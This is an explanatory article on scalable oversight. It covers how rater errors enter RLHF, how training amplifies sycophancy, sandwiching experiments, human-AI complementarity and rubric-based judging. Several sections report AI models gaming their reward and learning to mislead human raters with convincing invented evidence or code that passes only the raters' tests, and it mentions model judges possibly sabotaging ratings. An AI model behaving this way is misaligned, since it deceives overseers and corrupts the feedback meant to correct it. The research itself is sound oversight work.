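# Helping People Judge AI Outputs They Cannot Check Alone: Decomposition, Assistance and Recursive Evaluation

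## Why people misjudge model outputs, and what that does to training

Scalable oversight is the research problem of supervising AI models on tasks that their supervisors cannot reliably judge alone. Google DeepMind calls it amplified oversight. The problem arises because developers train many AI models partly on human judgements. A rater, a person asked to judge a model's output, picks the better of two answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind of answer raters pick. If the answer is a long legal memo or a few thousand lines of code, the rater may have no practical way to tell whether it is good, but developers still use the judgement in training.

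*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) named the problem, using a robot that cleans an office as its running example. The robot's owner cares about something like how happy they would be with the result after inspecting it for a few hours. Such a long inspection is impractical for every training example, so the designer relies on quicker signals, such as whether the owner looks pleased on walking in or whether any dirt is visible. These signals mostly agree with the long inspection, but not when the robot hides the mess under the rug.

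The 2016 proposals were mostly ways to stretch a small budget of careful inspections, for instance by inspecting a few episodes properly and training a predictor to estimate the rest. They work only if a person who takes the time gets the answer right, which is doubtful for much of what models now produce. Later work has added other ideas. Decomposition splits a task or a judgement into parts that a person can check one at a time. Assistance gives the rater a model's help, such as a critique (a written comment that points out a specific flaw) or an argument for one of the answers. Recursion uses raters who have such help to train better assistants, which then help with harder judgements. All of these methods cost money and bring failures of their own, so it helps to know first which kind of rater error they are meant to remove.

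### From comparisons to a trained model

The standard procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, describe its usual stages:

1. The developer fine-tunes a pretrained model on example prompts paired with good responses.
2. Raters compare the model's outputs for the same prompt, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices.
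3. The developer trains the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.

There are two reasons to use a reward model. First, step 3 needs far more scores than people could supply. Second, users often have only an implicit grasp of what they want and could not write it down as a formula. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) put this second reason at the centre of their proposal in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*.

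The reward model assigns each response y to a prompt x a number r(x, y). The usual assumption, known as the Bradley-Terry model, links these numbers to the raters' choices:

P(rater prefers y to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

When two answers have equal scores, raters are equally likely to prefer either one. They prefer the higher-scored answer 73% of the time when it leads by one point, and 88% of the time when it leads by two. The formula does not include correctness. If raters prefer a fluent wrong answer to a clumsy right one 60% of the time, a reward model that predicts their preferences perfectly will give the wrong answer the higher score.

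### Errors that average out and errors that do not

Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, attribute some rater errors to limited time, attention and care, which they treat as fixable. They consider the problem fundamental when tasks are so hard that people give poor feedback even with all the information and plenty of time. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that raters favour longer answers and fluent wrong ones, and that their standards drift over a long labelling job. Raters may also lose track of their own judgments. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose between pairs of chatbot answers, then on some trials showed them the answer they had rejected, labelled as their choice, and asked them to justify it. In 91% of 200 such trials, they did not notice the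 switch.

How much harm this does depends on how the errors are distributed. Random error means slips that are independent from one rater to the next and favour no particular kind of answer. Voting removes it. Suppose five raters judge whether an answer is correct, each is right 75% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right when at least three of them are:

10 × 0.75³ × 0.25² + 5 × 0.75⁴ × 0.25 + 0.75⁵ ≈ 0.26 + 0.40 + 0.24 = 0.90

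With eleven raters the figure is about 97%, and it keeps climbing towards 100%.

Real raters fall well short of this. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people fact-checked sentences written by Google's Gemini chatbot. Individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote over an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence was right only 80.6% of the time. A little of the shortfall may arise because the study counted ties as "inaccurate" and not every sentence had five ratings. Most of it probably comes from errors that raters share, such as a common misconception or a misleading page at the top of the search results, and from items that are hard for everyone.

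A hypothetical example shows how a small share of deceptive items can limit the accuracy of majority voting. Suppose each rater is right 90% of the time on four-fifths of the items and 15% of the time on the remaining fifth, where the wrong answer looks right. The average rater scores 75%. A majority of five is right on 99% of the easy items and fewer than 3% of the deceptive ones, or 80% overall, which is about what Jain and colleagues measured. A hundred raters would do no better, because a majority of five is already right on nearly all the easy items, and adding raters lowers accuracy on the deceptive ones.

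This is systematic error, in which mistakes lean the same way on the same kind of item. It is hard to spot from inside a labelling operation because raters who make the same mistake agree with each other. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make this point about raters who work under the same stressful conditions. They offer a hypothesis without new data, but the statistical part holds for any shared cause of error, because checks based on agreement between raters will not catch the bias. Anyone buying ratings can test for it using items with reference answers, which are treated as correct, usually because experts supplied them. If the accuracy of the majority answer levels off well below 100% as ratings per item increase, the remaining error is systematic, and the money is better spent on something other than more raters.

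Training a reward model is a form of averaging, so the same distinction applies. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that a reward model trained with a quarter of its labels replaced by random ones still scored 80.4% on RewardBench, a standard test, competitive with training on clean labels. With half of them random, it scored 75.7%. When Wu flipped 30% of the labels, the reward signal stayed largely intact if the flipped labels were on the clearest comparisons, but was nearly destroyed if they were on the closest ones. Human mistakes tend to fall on the close comparisons. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a widely used public dataset, are noisy, against under 4% in another dataset, HelpSteer, and notes that raters disagree most on complex or ambiguous prompts.

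Accuracy on held-out comparisons, the usual measure of a reward model's quality, gives little warning when labels are wrong. In Wu's experiments, randomly flipping a tenth of the labels lowered it by 0.9 percentage points, a drop that few audits would flag. The two reward models tested were small, with at most 2 billion parameters, and the larger one tolerated about twice as much label corruption, so the exact thresholds may not apply to current systems.

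### What training does with a systematic error

In step 3, a lean in the ratings becomes a larger lean in the outputs. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work this out for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief. If training finds the best trade-off between reward and drift, the new probability of an answer is proportional to

(old probability) × e^(β r(x, y))

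where β measures how hard training pushes on the reward. Take a prompt with two possible answers, one that corrects the user and one that agrees with them, and a starting model that gives each half the time. Let raters prefer the agreeable answer in 55% of comparisons, a lean that a small audit could easily miss. The Bradley-Terry formula turns this into a score gap of ln(55/45), or 0.2, and after training the odds of the agreeable answer are (55/45)^β. At β = 1 the model agrees 55% of the time, at β = 10 it agrees 88% of the time, and at β = 20, 98%. Collecting more ratings only pins down the 55% more precisely.

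This kind of bias is common in practice. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user states a wrong belief, generated 64 answers to each that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them, and scored the answers with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. The researchers then sampled several answers per prompt and kept the top-scoring one, which is a simple way of applying optimisation pressure. Sampling more answers increased sycophancy on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and reduced it on the rest.

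In 2023 experiments by Gao and colleagues, cited in *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026), training against a fixed reward model steadily raised the scores that model gave, while true quality peaked and then fell. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* argues that enough optimization pressure causes the same problem with every judge except proof checkers, program execution and the rules of games.

The best-known experiment on whether training teaches models to fool people, and not only reward models, is by Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used two models of 7 billion parameters, small even at the time. One answered two-option questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and argued for its choice, and the other wrote short programs. For the questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on general chatbot preferences and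 one on people's ratings of arguments about such passages. For programming, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because raters in a pilot study had mostly relied on two or three simple tests of their own. Then, on 250 problems per task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge each program.

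RLHF barely improved correctness. What changed was the raters' verdicts:

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

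The raters were trying as hard as before RLHF, and spent slightly longer on programs, but the outputs had become harder to judge. Wrong answers cited more convincing invented evidence and no longer contradicted themselves halfway through. Wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, and often passed every test the rater wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed all of the rater's tests but only 26.8% of the full set, while the starting model's program failed at least one of the rater's tests but passed 58.3% of the full set.

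Later work has undercut part of this. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post for the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code. They found that the training software had cut the passages so short that 86 to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained, and that the reward models never received the passage at all. They reran the question task with the general reward model, a newer language model, full passages for both models and some room to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, along with reward. When they restored the truncation but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as reward rose, so truncation alone does not explain the original decline. They did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model, though about a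 third of its prompts had also lost their endings. Wen and colleagues replied that a reward model without the passage represents a real rater who has no time to read it.

The human figures are still valid measurements of how often people accepted wrong answers from those particular models, but they are poor evidence that ordinary RLHF has this effect, or one of this size. Chandna and colleagues do not dispute that optimising for approval creates an incentive to mislead, and they point out that training on user feedback has had this result in production systems. The two sets of results also fit together rather well. When the judge had no access to the passage, it could reward only how an answer sounded. Once it had the passage, it rewarded correct answers. A rater with three minutes and 5,000 tokens to read is somewhere in between, and helping raters moves them closer to the position of the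 judge with the passage.

### Is checking easier than producing?

Help of this kind can only work if checking an answer is easier than producing one. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Jan Leike called the relative ease of checking a very general principle that holds across many domains. A sudoku that takes an hour to solve takes a minute to check. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) explains that producing an answer involves searching a vast space of possibilities, while checking one does not. Anyone who can check answers can in principle also produce them, by proposing candidates and testing each one, so the search is what makes producing harder. Something similar seems to hold for taste. *The Future of Facts* (2026) observes that people recognise the brilliance of Shakespeare's prose without being able to write it.

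There is direct evidence, at least in mathematics, that models can check solutions more reliably than they write them. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models solve very hard open-ended problems and then check their own solutions step by step. All three judged steps correctly more often than they had produced correct steps.

The principle has exceptions. Leike gave two in a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*: encrypting a message is much easier than breaking the encryption, and signing your name is easier than telling whether a given scribble is your signature. He still expects the principle to hold for academic research, including AI alignment research. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) identifies a broader class of exceptions, tasks with many right answers. The producer needs to find only one of them, while the checker has to judge any answer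 submitted, including borderline ones. For example, drawing two networks that are wired differently is trivial, but deciding whether two arbitrary large networks differ can be very hard.

A further weakness in open-ended work is that, where no exact check exists, the checker has to rely on an approximate sense of quality. *Rubric Curriculum RL* notes that selecting outputs this way raises their expected quality but doesn't guarantee that any one of them is correct. Systematic errors can therefore get through.

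Checking a long technical argument may take a tenth of the effort of writing it and still be too hard for a rater who has only ten minutes or lacks the training. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) argues that tools extend what raters can check but don't remove the limit, because the rater still has to operate the tool, interpret its output and trust that it works. Formal verification, in which a program checks every step of a proof, settles claims that someone can state formally, but many important tasks are hard to state that way.

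### Why people are still asked

Models can also rate outputs, and on some tasks they do it better than people. In the fact-checking study, the model was right 87.7% of the time, more often than the human majority. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) assume in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's account of its safety strategy, that careful human oversight will be too expensive for every output and that cheaper AI judges will do most of the judging. They also expect those judges to be less accurate than careful human oversight and usually weaker than the models they judge.

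People are then still needed to train the AI judges and measure how good they are. Jain and colleagues give other reasons for keeping human judgement. People are right by definition about what they want. A sufficiently capable model might also sabotage the ratings it gives, and institutions have far more experience guarding against dishonest people than against dishonest models. Model judges also have simpler weaknesses. Across thirteen models that Wu tested, the median model abandoned its stated preference in 91% of trials when the experimenter pressured it.

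The most practical reason is that people and models make different mistakes. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compared groups of three unaided raters with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet on 3,957 safety-related items. The groups and the model were about equally accurate, at 62.5% and 65.3%, but on 12.7% of the items the group was right and the model was wrong. People's errors also correlated less with a model's (0.41) than Sonnet's errors did with Gemini's (0.60). On these tasks, a few people with no special training were a better source of corrections than a second model.

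## Testing whether a form of help works

An experiment can settle whether a kind of help makes raters more accurate only if someone knows the right answers, because otherwise the experimenter can't score the raters' judgments. The task must also be one where raters can't already tell good outputs from bad ones, or the help has nothing to improve. Experimenters therefore usually pick tasks that experts can judge and recruit raters who are not experts.

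### Sandwiching

Ajeya Cotra proposed this design in 2021 and called it sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between the raters' and the experts'. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman, Hyun and colleagues turned the proposal into a protocol and ran a small trial.

One example, from Cotra, is medical advice. A language model has learned from more medical research than any one clinician, but also from a lot of debunked research and amateur opinion. People with no medical training try to get reliably good advice from it. They may question the model, compare its answers or train it further, but they may not ask a clinician or consult the medical literature. When they believe they have succeeded, clinicians grade the result. The researchers then revise the method and start again.

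The aim is a method that works on the first attempt, before any expert has graded anything. On tasks where models outperform every expert, nobody will be able to do the grading, and the test simulates this by using non-experts. The ban on expert input matters because a team that tunes its method on the experts' answers has used information it will not have when the method is needed.

Bowman and colleagues simplified the design in two ways. Their participants could only talk to the model, not retrain it, and existing reference answers took the place of live experts. In that form, and with some lessons that Shi and colleagues drew from their 2026 study, a test goes like this:

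1. Pick items that unaided raters and the model both often get wrong, and that experts or a checked answer key can settle. Try 100 to 200 items from each candidate task before committing to it.
2. Record the model's own answer to every item.
3. Recruit people without the relevant expertise and assign them at random to work with or without the help. Nobody should see the same item twice.
4. Keep the reference answers away from the raters, and from whoever is designing the help, until the scoring.
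5. Collect the same number of ratings per item in each condition, on the same answer form.
6. Score people and model against the reference answers, item by item, and keep the paired results.

Step 1 has become the hardest. Shi and colleagues wanted tasks on which their screening model scored below 70% and at least 90% of the reference answers were correct. They reviewed more than forty benchmarks, and the most common reason for rejecting one was that the model did too well. The model scored about 96% on two of them, one of which was about spotting backdoors in code.

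Errors in the reference answers shrink whatever effect the help has. Suppose the items have two options, a tenth of the reference answers are wrong, and these mistakes have nothing to do with the raters' own. A rater whose true accuracy is a then gets a measured accuracy of

0.9a + 0.1(1 − a) = 0.1 + 0.8a

If 10% of the reference answers to a set of yes-or-no questions are wrong at random, a flawless rater scores 90%, and a true gain of ten percentage points appears as eight. Reference answers written by a model are riskier, because a rater who copies the same mistakes from a similar model gets credit for them.

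Shi and colleagues found two errors of the kind step 5 covers in their own data, and each was large enough to change a conclusion. On one dataset, leftover ratings from before the main study gave the unaided condition 7.26 responses per question, against about 3.15 with help. Larger groups vote more accurately, so the extra ratings reversed the apparent effect of the help. On another dataset, the software that read the answers discarded 25.8% of the unaided ratings because people had typed them in an unexpected format. It discarded only 0.08% in one assisted condition, where the form left less room for variation. That difference accounted for most of the help's apparent advantage.

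### A chat window as the only help

The help in the 2022 trial was simple. Participants could ask a model anything they liked in a chat window. Anthropic had trained the model, which had 52 billion parameters, with RLHF to be a helpful assistant. It often made mistakes on both of the trial's multiple-choice tests, MMLU and QuALITY. MMLU is a collection of practice questions for exams from high-school to professional level. QuALITY asks about stories of around 5,000 words, which take 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had five minutes per question.

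Surge AI, a data-labelling company, supplied five people for each test. Each person answered 100 questions with the model, then a different 100 without the model or web search. They could restart the conversation with the model, and they gave a confidence level for every answer. After each question, they saw the correct answer.

| Who answered | MMLU | Timed QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| One person, unaided | 57.2% | 48.6% |
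| Four people, unaided, voting | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, voting | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

A vote counted for more when the voter was more confident. The best prompting method had the model reason step by step twenty times and kept the attempt that a reward model scored highest.

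A person with the model therefore beat the model's best score by about ten points on both tests, and beat a person alone by 18 and 28 points. According to their notes, participants working on MMLU asked for facts and definitions before asking for an answer, so that a wrong answer would not influence them. They also asked the model about each option in a separate true-or-false question, resetting the conversation in between, to see whether it contradicted itself. They learned to trust its recall of facts and to distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. On QuALITY they asked for a quotation from the story and then looked it up.

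Their confidence rose faster than their accuracy. On MMLU, their average confidence was 54% without the model, slightly below their actual score, and 80% with it, slightly above. The group's combined confidence reached the maximum of 99% on 84 of the 100 assisted MMLU questions, but the group answered only 81% of those correctly. Using raters' confidence to select trustworthy judgements would have kept most of the wrong ones.

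The assisted and unaided questions were different samples, so one set could have been easier by chance. By the usual formula, the 12-point rise in the MMLU vote is a little under two standard errors. The 36-point rise on QuALITY is almost six standard errors, far more than chance could explain.

Bowman and colleagues also left out one of the five people on each test. These two had scored 84% and 89% unaided, well above the model, so they did not fit the sandwiching setup, which requires the model to outperform the unaided person. Including them would have raised average unaided accuracy to about 63% on MMLU and 57% on QuALITY, still below the model's best. Leaving them out is defensible, but it makes it harder to see cases where help does nothing for a capable person.

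Showing raters the correct answers is a bigger departure from real conditions, where a rater judging something new never finds out who was right. It may not have mattered much here, since assisted accuracy improved by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the work.

### Answering what you know and copying the rest

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reexamined the transcripts to find out what had produced the gains. On MMLU, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages on questions they answered correctly and 5.6 on those they got wrong, the opposite of what one might expect if cross-examining the model were responsible. Each additional message was associated with 7% lower odds of a correct answer, and accuracy was highest when participants sent no messages. Resetting the conversation was also associated with more errors. The same pattern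 appeared in a replication with a stronger model, but on QuALITY there was no such relationship in either dataset.

This does not show that questioning the model does harm, because people ask more about questions they find hard and would get more of those wrong anyway. But it fits a simpler explanation, which Recchia and colleagues suggest as a likely contributor: participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the others.

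A rough calculation shows how far that strategy could take them. Suppose a person knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses among the four options on the rest. An unaided score of 57.2% then implies that k is about 43%, because 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.25 ≈ 0.57. Now let the same person copy the model wherever they would have guessed, and let the model be right on 57.2% of those questions, as it was overall. Their score becomes

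0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 ≈ 0.76

The measured figure was 75.4%. The match is this close partly by luck, because real people have partial knowledge and the questions they know are probably easier for the model as well. Still, the calculation shows that someone could get the MMLU result without any skill at telling when the model is wrong.

The voting scores also suggest that the assisted participants were copying the same mistakes. Combining four people's answers added nine points on MMLU when they worked unaided, but fewer than three when they had the model.

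The trouble with this strategy is that its benefit disappears as models improve. If the model is right on a share m of the questions, the strategy beats the model alone by

k + (1 − k)m − m = k(1 − m)

which is the share of questions that the person knows and the model gets wrong. With k at 43%, the gain is 18 points when the model scores 57%, 9 points when it scores 80%, 4 points when it scores 90% and less than 1 point when it scores 98%. Meanwhile the pair's total score climbs from 76% to 99%, so an experimenter who reported only that total would conclude that the help was working better and better. At every stage the person accepts every wrong answer on the questions they don't know, and those are the questions on which they needed help. Harder tasks make matters worse by lowering k.

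The QuALITY result is the more encouraging of the two because participants had an easy and fairly decisive check. They had not read the stories and had little knowledge to fall back on, but they could search the text for a quotation. The MMLU participants had no comparable check. They could look for contradictions, but a model that is consistently wrong does not contradict itself.

The advantage disappeared when the same researchers chose questions that few participants could answer unaided. In the longer version of *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) report that people chatting with GPT-3.5 scored 71%, while the model alone scored 75%.

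### What a method has to beat

An assisted score means little until it stands next to the scores that cheaper arrangements would have given. Four comparisons are worth the cost.

One comparison is with unaided people, who should have the time and tools they would have on the job. Participants in the 2022 study could not use a search engine. With one, they might have achieved part of the gain on MMLU without any model.

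The second comparison is with the model alone, given the best prompt anyone can find. The choice of prompt matters. On MMLU, a person with the model scored 18 points higher than the model answering directly, but only 10 points higher than the model with its best prompt.

The third baseline is simple deference, in which the rater accepts the assistant's answer every time. It differs from the model-alone baseline when the assistant and the separately tested model have different tools. In Shi and colleagues' study, the models tested alone could search the web on two of the datasets, while the models that helped the raters could not. In a stricter version of simple deference, raters copy the assistant's answer only when they don't know the answer themselves. An experimenter can calculate this baseline without running another condition, by asking raters for an answer and a confidence level before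 they see the help, then keeping the confident answers and replacing the rest with the model's. Help that does no better than this stricter baseline has not improved raters' ability to judge the model.

The last baseline is open consultancy, in which the model argues for the answer it rates most likely to be correct, and the rater decides whether to accept it. Debate experiments often use a different kind of consultancy, in which the experimenter makes the model argue for the wrong answer half the time. That gives the experimenter plenty of wrong answers to study, but it also makes deferring to the model a poor strategy. Recchia and colleagues point out that real raters, by contrast, know that the model is usually right, which may bias them towards agreeing. A new method that beats consultancy with a model that is wrong half the time might still do worse than open consultancy.

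Recchia and colleagues describe two versions of open consultancy. Roger, who introduced the term in 2024, meant a model rewarded during training for convincing the evaluator. Kenton and colleagues later used it for a model that simply gives its answer and reasons, without such training. The trained version is harder to beat. It is also arguably closer to practice, because training on human approval also rewards being convincing. Recchia and colleagues used the easier, untrained version and still found it difficult to beat reliably.

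### Pairs against the better partner

Much of the research on people working with AI makes only the first of these comparisons, which can make a loss look like a success. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. Vaccaro and colleagues expressed the results as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, with a small correction for sample size.

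On average, combinations of people and AI did clearly better than people alone (g = 0.64, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.74). But they did worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.23, from −0.39 to −0.07).

What mattered most was which partner was stronger. Where people were better alone, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). Where the AI was better alone, adding a person made things worse (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one team's experiments, which used the same interface and the same AI accuracy on different tasks:

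| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Their proposed explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the machine. That would be a problem for scalable oversight, where the model is by definition the stronger partner. Tasks in which people choose among fixed options, as raters usually do, showed losses (g = −0.27), while tasks in which they create something showed a small gain that could be due to chance (g = 0.19). Showing people the AI's explanation or its confidence made no significant difference.

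The average deserves less weight than the split. Results varied greatly between experiments, all of which predate current models. Recchia and colleagues note that the experiments from 2022 and 2023, taken separately, show no overall effect in either direction. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the meta-analysis provides little evidence about other ways of dividing the work.

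The 2022 chat trial is an exception to the pattern, since its model was stronger than its participants and the pair still did better than the model alone. This may be because participants saw the correct answers as they went. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reviewed the same 74 papers in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* and found that only ten had conditions with such feedback. When people received the AI's explanations without feedback, the combination did worse than the better partner (g = −0.31). When they received both, it tended to do better (g = 0.30, though the interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48).

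None of the papers varied feedback within an experiment, so other differences between the studies could be responsible. The small improvement between halves in the chat trial also counts against this explanation, unless people learned most of what they could from the first few questions. It is sensible to give test participants whatever training the real raters will get. Any labelling operation can offer practice on items with known answers, but it can't provide correct answers for live items, so participants should not see correct answers during the test itself.

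### Which mistakes do raters catch?

Overall accuracy, even against good baselines, hides something that matters for oversight. Raters are there to catch the model's mistakes, and help can make them more accurate on average while they catch fewer. Shi and colleagues define the quantities needed to see this. Let H = 1 when the person (or a group's vote) is right about an item and H = 0 when they are wrong, and let A do the same for the model. Then

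opportunity = P(H = 1, A = 0)

risk = P(H = 0, A = 1)

Opportunity is the share of items on which using the person's answer would correct the model. Risk is the share on which it would replace a right answer with a wrong one. A perfect router, which always picks a correct answer when either side has one, scores

P(A = 1) + opportunity

A perfect router picks the right answer whenever either the person or the model has it. It beats the model by the share of cases where only the person is right (the opportunity), and it beats the person by the share where only the model is right (the risk). Its gain over the better of the two is therefore the smaller of these shares. In Shi and colleagues' comparison of unaided groups with Claude Sonnet, the opportunity was 12.7% and the risk 15.5%, and a perfect router would have scored 78.0%.

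The remaining two quantities split the person's accuracy by whether the model is right:

q₁ = P(H = 1 given A = 1) and q₀ = P(H = 1 given A = 0)

The person's overall accuracy is P(A = 1) × q₁ + P(A = 0) × q₀, where q₁ is their accuracy when the model is right (A = 1) and q₀ is their accuracy when it is wrong (A = 0). The more often the model is right, the less q₀ affects overall accuracy. If the model is right 90% of the time, a one-point rise in q₁ offsets a nine-point fall in q₀.

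An invented case shows what can happen. Take 100 items with two options each, of which the model gets 70 right and 30 wrong, and suppose raters score as follows:

| | Correct where the model is right (of 70) | Correct where the model is wrong (of 30) | Correct overall (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided raters | 45 | 18 | 63 |
| Assisted raters | 63 | 9 | 72 |

The help is a success by the usual measures, since assisted raters beat unaided raters by nine points and the model by two. But q₀ has fallen from 60% to 30%, so the raters now catch half as many of the model's 30 mistakes as they did unaided, and fewer than they would by tossing a coin.

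How much this matters depends on how the ratings are used. If the rater's answer is final and the goal is to get as many of these 100 questions right as possible, assisted raters are the best choice. If the ratings are used to train the model, assisted raters are a much worse choice, because they approve 21 of its 30 wrong answers, while unaided raters approve 12. Training would then reward the model for more of the mistakes it already makes.

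The help also reduced the possible gain from combining the raters' answers with the model's. Opportunity fell from 18 items to 9, and the perfect router's score from 88 to 79, because the raters made more of their errors on items the model also got wrong. If errors were independent, unaided raters and the model would both be wrong on about 11 items (37% of 30), close to the actual 12. Aided raters and the model would both be wrong on about 8 (28% of 30), but the actual number was 21.

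Shi and colleagues measured a milder version of this in 2026. One form of help raised overall accuracy by two percentage points, but accuracy on the items Google's Gemini got wrong fell from 36% to 22%.

The perfect router's score includes lucky guesses. In the invented case, tossing a coin on every item would give the right answer on about 15 of the model's 30 mistakes, so a perfect router would score about 85 out of 100. The unaided raters' opportunity of 18 is only slightly better than those 15. No real router can tell a lucky guess from knowledge, so the perfect router's score is an upper limit that should not be expected in practice. Comparing q₀ with the guessing rate is a better sign of whether raters can catch the model's mistakes.

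Measuring q₀ well takes many more items than measuring overall accuracy. If the model is right 90% of the time, a 100-item test contains about ten model errors, so a q₀ of 50% has a margin of roughly 30 points either way. Narrowing the margin to ten points takes about a hundred model errors, which means a thousand items. Adding items that the model gets wrong can save money, but raters who notice that the assistant is often mistaken will trust it less than they would on the job. Keeping the model's real error rate and paying for the larger test is safer.

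## Breaking a judgement into smaller ones

A rater who cannot judge a whole answer may still be able to judge parts of it. Decomposition uses this in three ways. Raters can check a finished output claim by claim or against a list of criteria. A model can build the output from small pieces while raters check them. Or a model can rewrite a finished solution in parts that a person can follow. In each case, someone has to combine the judgements of the parts into a judgement of the whole, and small errors can add up.

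### Claims and criteria

DeepMind's 2022 chatbot Sparrow is an early example of rating by rule. Its developers split good behaviour into 23 rules, such as not making threats and not pretending to be human. A rater received one rule, tried to talk the chatbot into breaking it, and reported whether the chatbot did. The developers used these reports to train a model that estimated how likely a reply was to break a given rule. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) applied the idea to passages. Raters marked the parts of a long answer that were irrelevant or factually wrong and noted what was missing. Each kind of error had its own reward model, so training could penalise the faulty sentence instead of the whole answer.

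The common way to break up a judgement today is with a rubric, a list of criteria for one task, each marked yes or no or given a number of points. Rubrics may well make raters more consistent. In *DETECT* (2025), people who reviewed simplified German texts with refined criteria reached an agreement score of 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. An earlier study with the unrefined criteria reported 0.32, though with different reviewers.

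However, a rubric can raise agreement without improving accuracy, just by directing everyone to the features that are easiest to see. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), model-written essays beat student essays by 18.35 points on a Korean writing rubric with 16 criteria. The models gained their lead on formal features and organisation. Students came first or tied for first on creativity and natural phrasing, where readers agreed only weakly. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clearer rubrics made model raters agree more with each other but not with people.

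Evidence that rubrics make people more accurate is thin, and the largest recent comparison suggests the opposite. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.6 to answer 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality, prompting it for excellent, good or intermediate depth, precision, completeness, clarity, judgement and nuance. Fifty-one practising lawyers then either scored answers one at a time against a rubric that legal experts had written for the task, or compared them in pairs without a rubric. In the paired comparisons, the lawyers preferred the answer of higher intended quality 66.9% of the time. The rubric scores ranked it higher 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half, where chance would give 50%. The median time was 1.9 minutes for a comparison and 4.7 minutes for a rubric score. On about three-quarters of the criteria, answers of different quality received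 the same points.

The lawyers without a rubric also had the advantage of seeing two answers side by side, and nobody tested lawyers who had both a rubric and a pair of answers to compare. Better answers also tended to be longer. The researchers regenerated the weaker answers to reverse the length difference and had lawyers judge 300 of the new pairs. They estimated that about 66% of the paired comparisons' advantage over chance was associated with length. Removing that share would leave the comparisons at about 56%, close to the rubric scores, which may also partly reflect length. The effect of length need not be a bias, since length can be a fair sign of thoroughness in legal work. But the study gives little reason to think that scoring answers one at a time with a rubric helps experienced people see quality they would otherwise miss.

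The quality of a rubric strongly affects how well people judge with it. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,147 hard pairs of answers. In many pairs, the worse answer looked better because it was longer, better formatted or more confident. Experts wrote two to ten yes-or-no criteria for each task from the instruction alone, before seeing any answers. On a random 100 of the pairs, two people picked the better answer 92.0% of the time with the experts' criteria and 61.0% of the time with criteria written by Google's Gemini. In one case, the instruction asked for a fetishistic description of a real singer. The experts' criteria required a refusal, but the model-written criteria required the requested details and so favoured the answer that complied.

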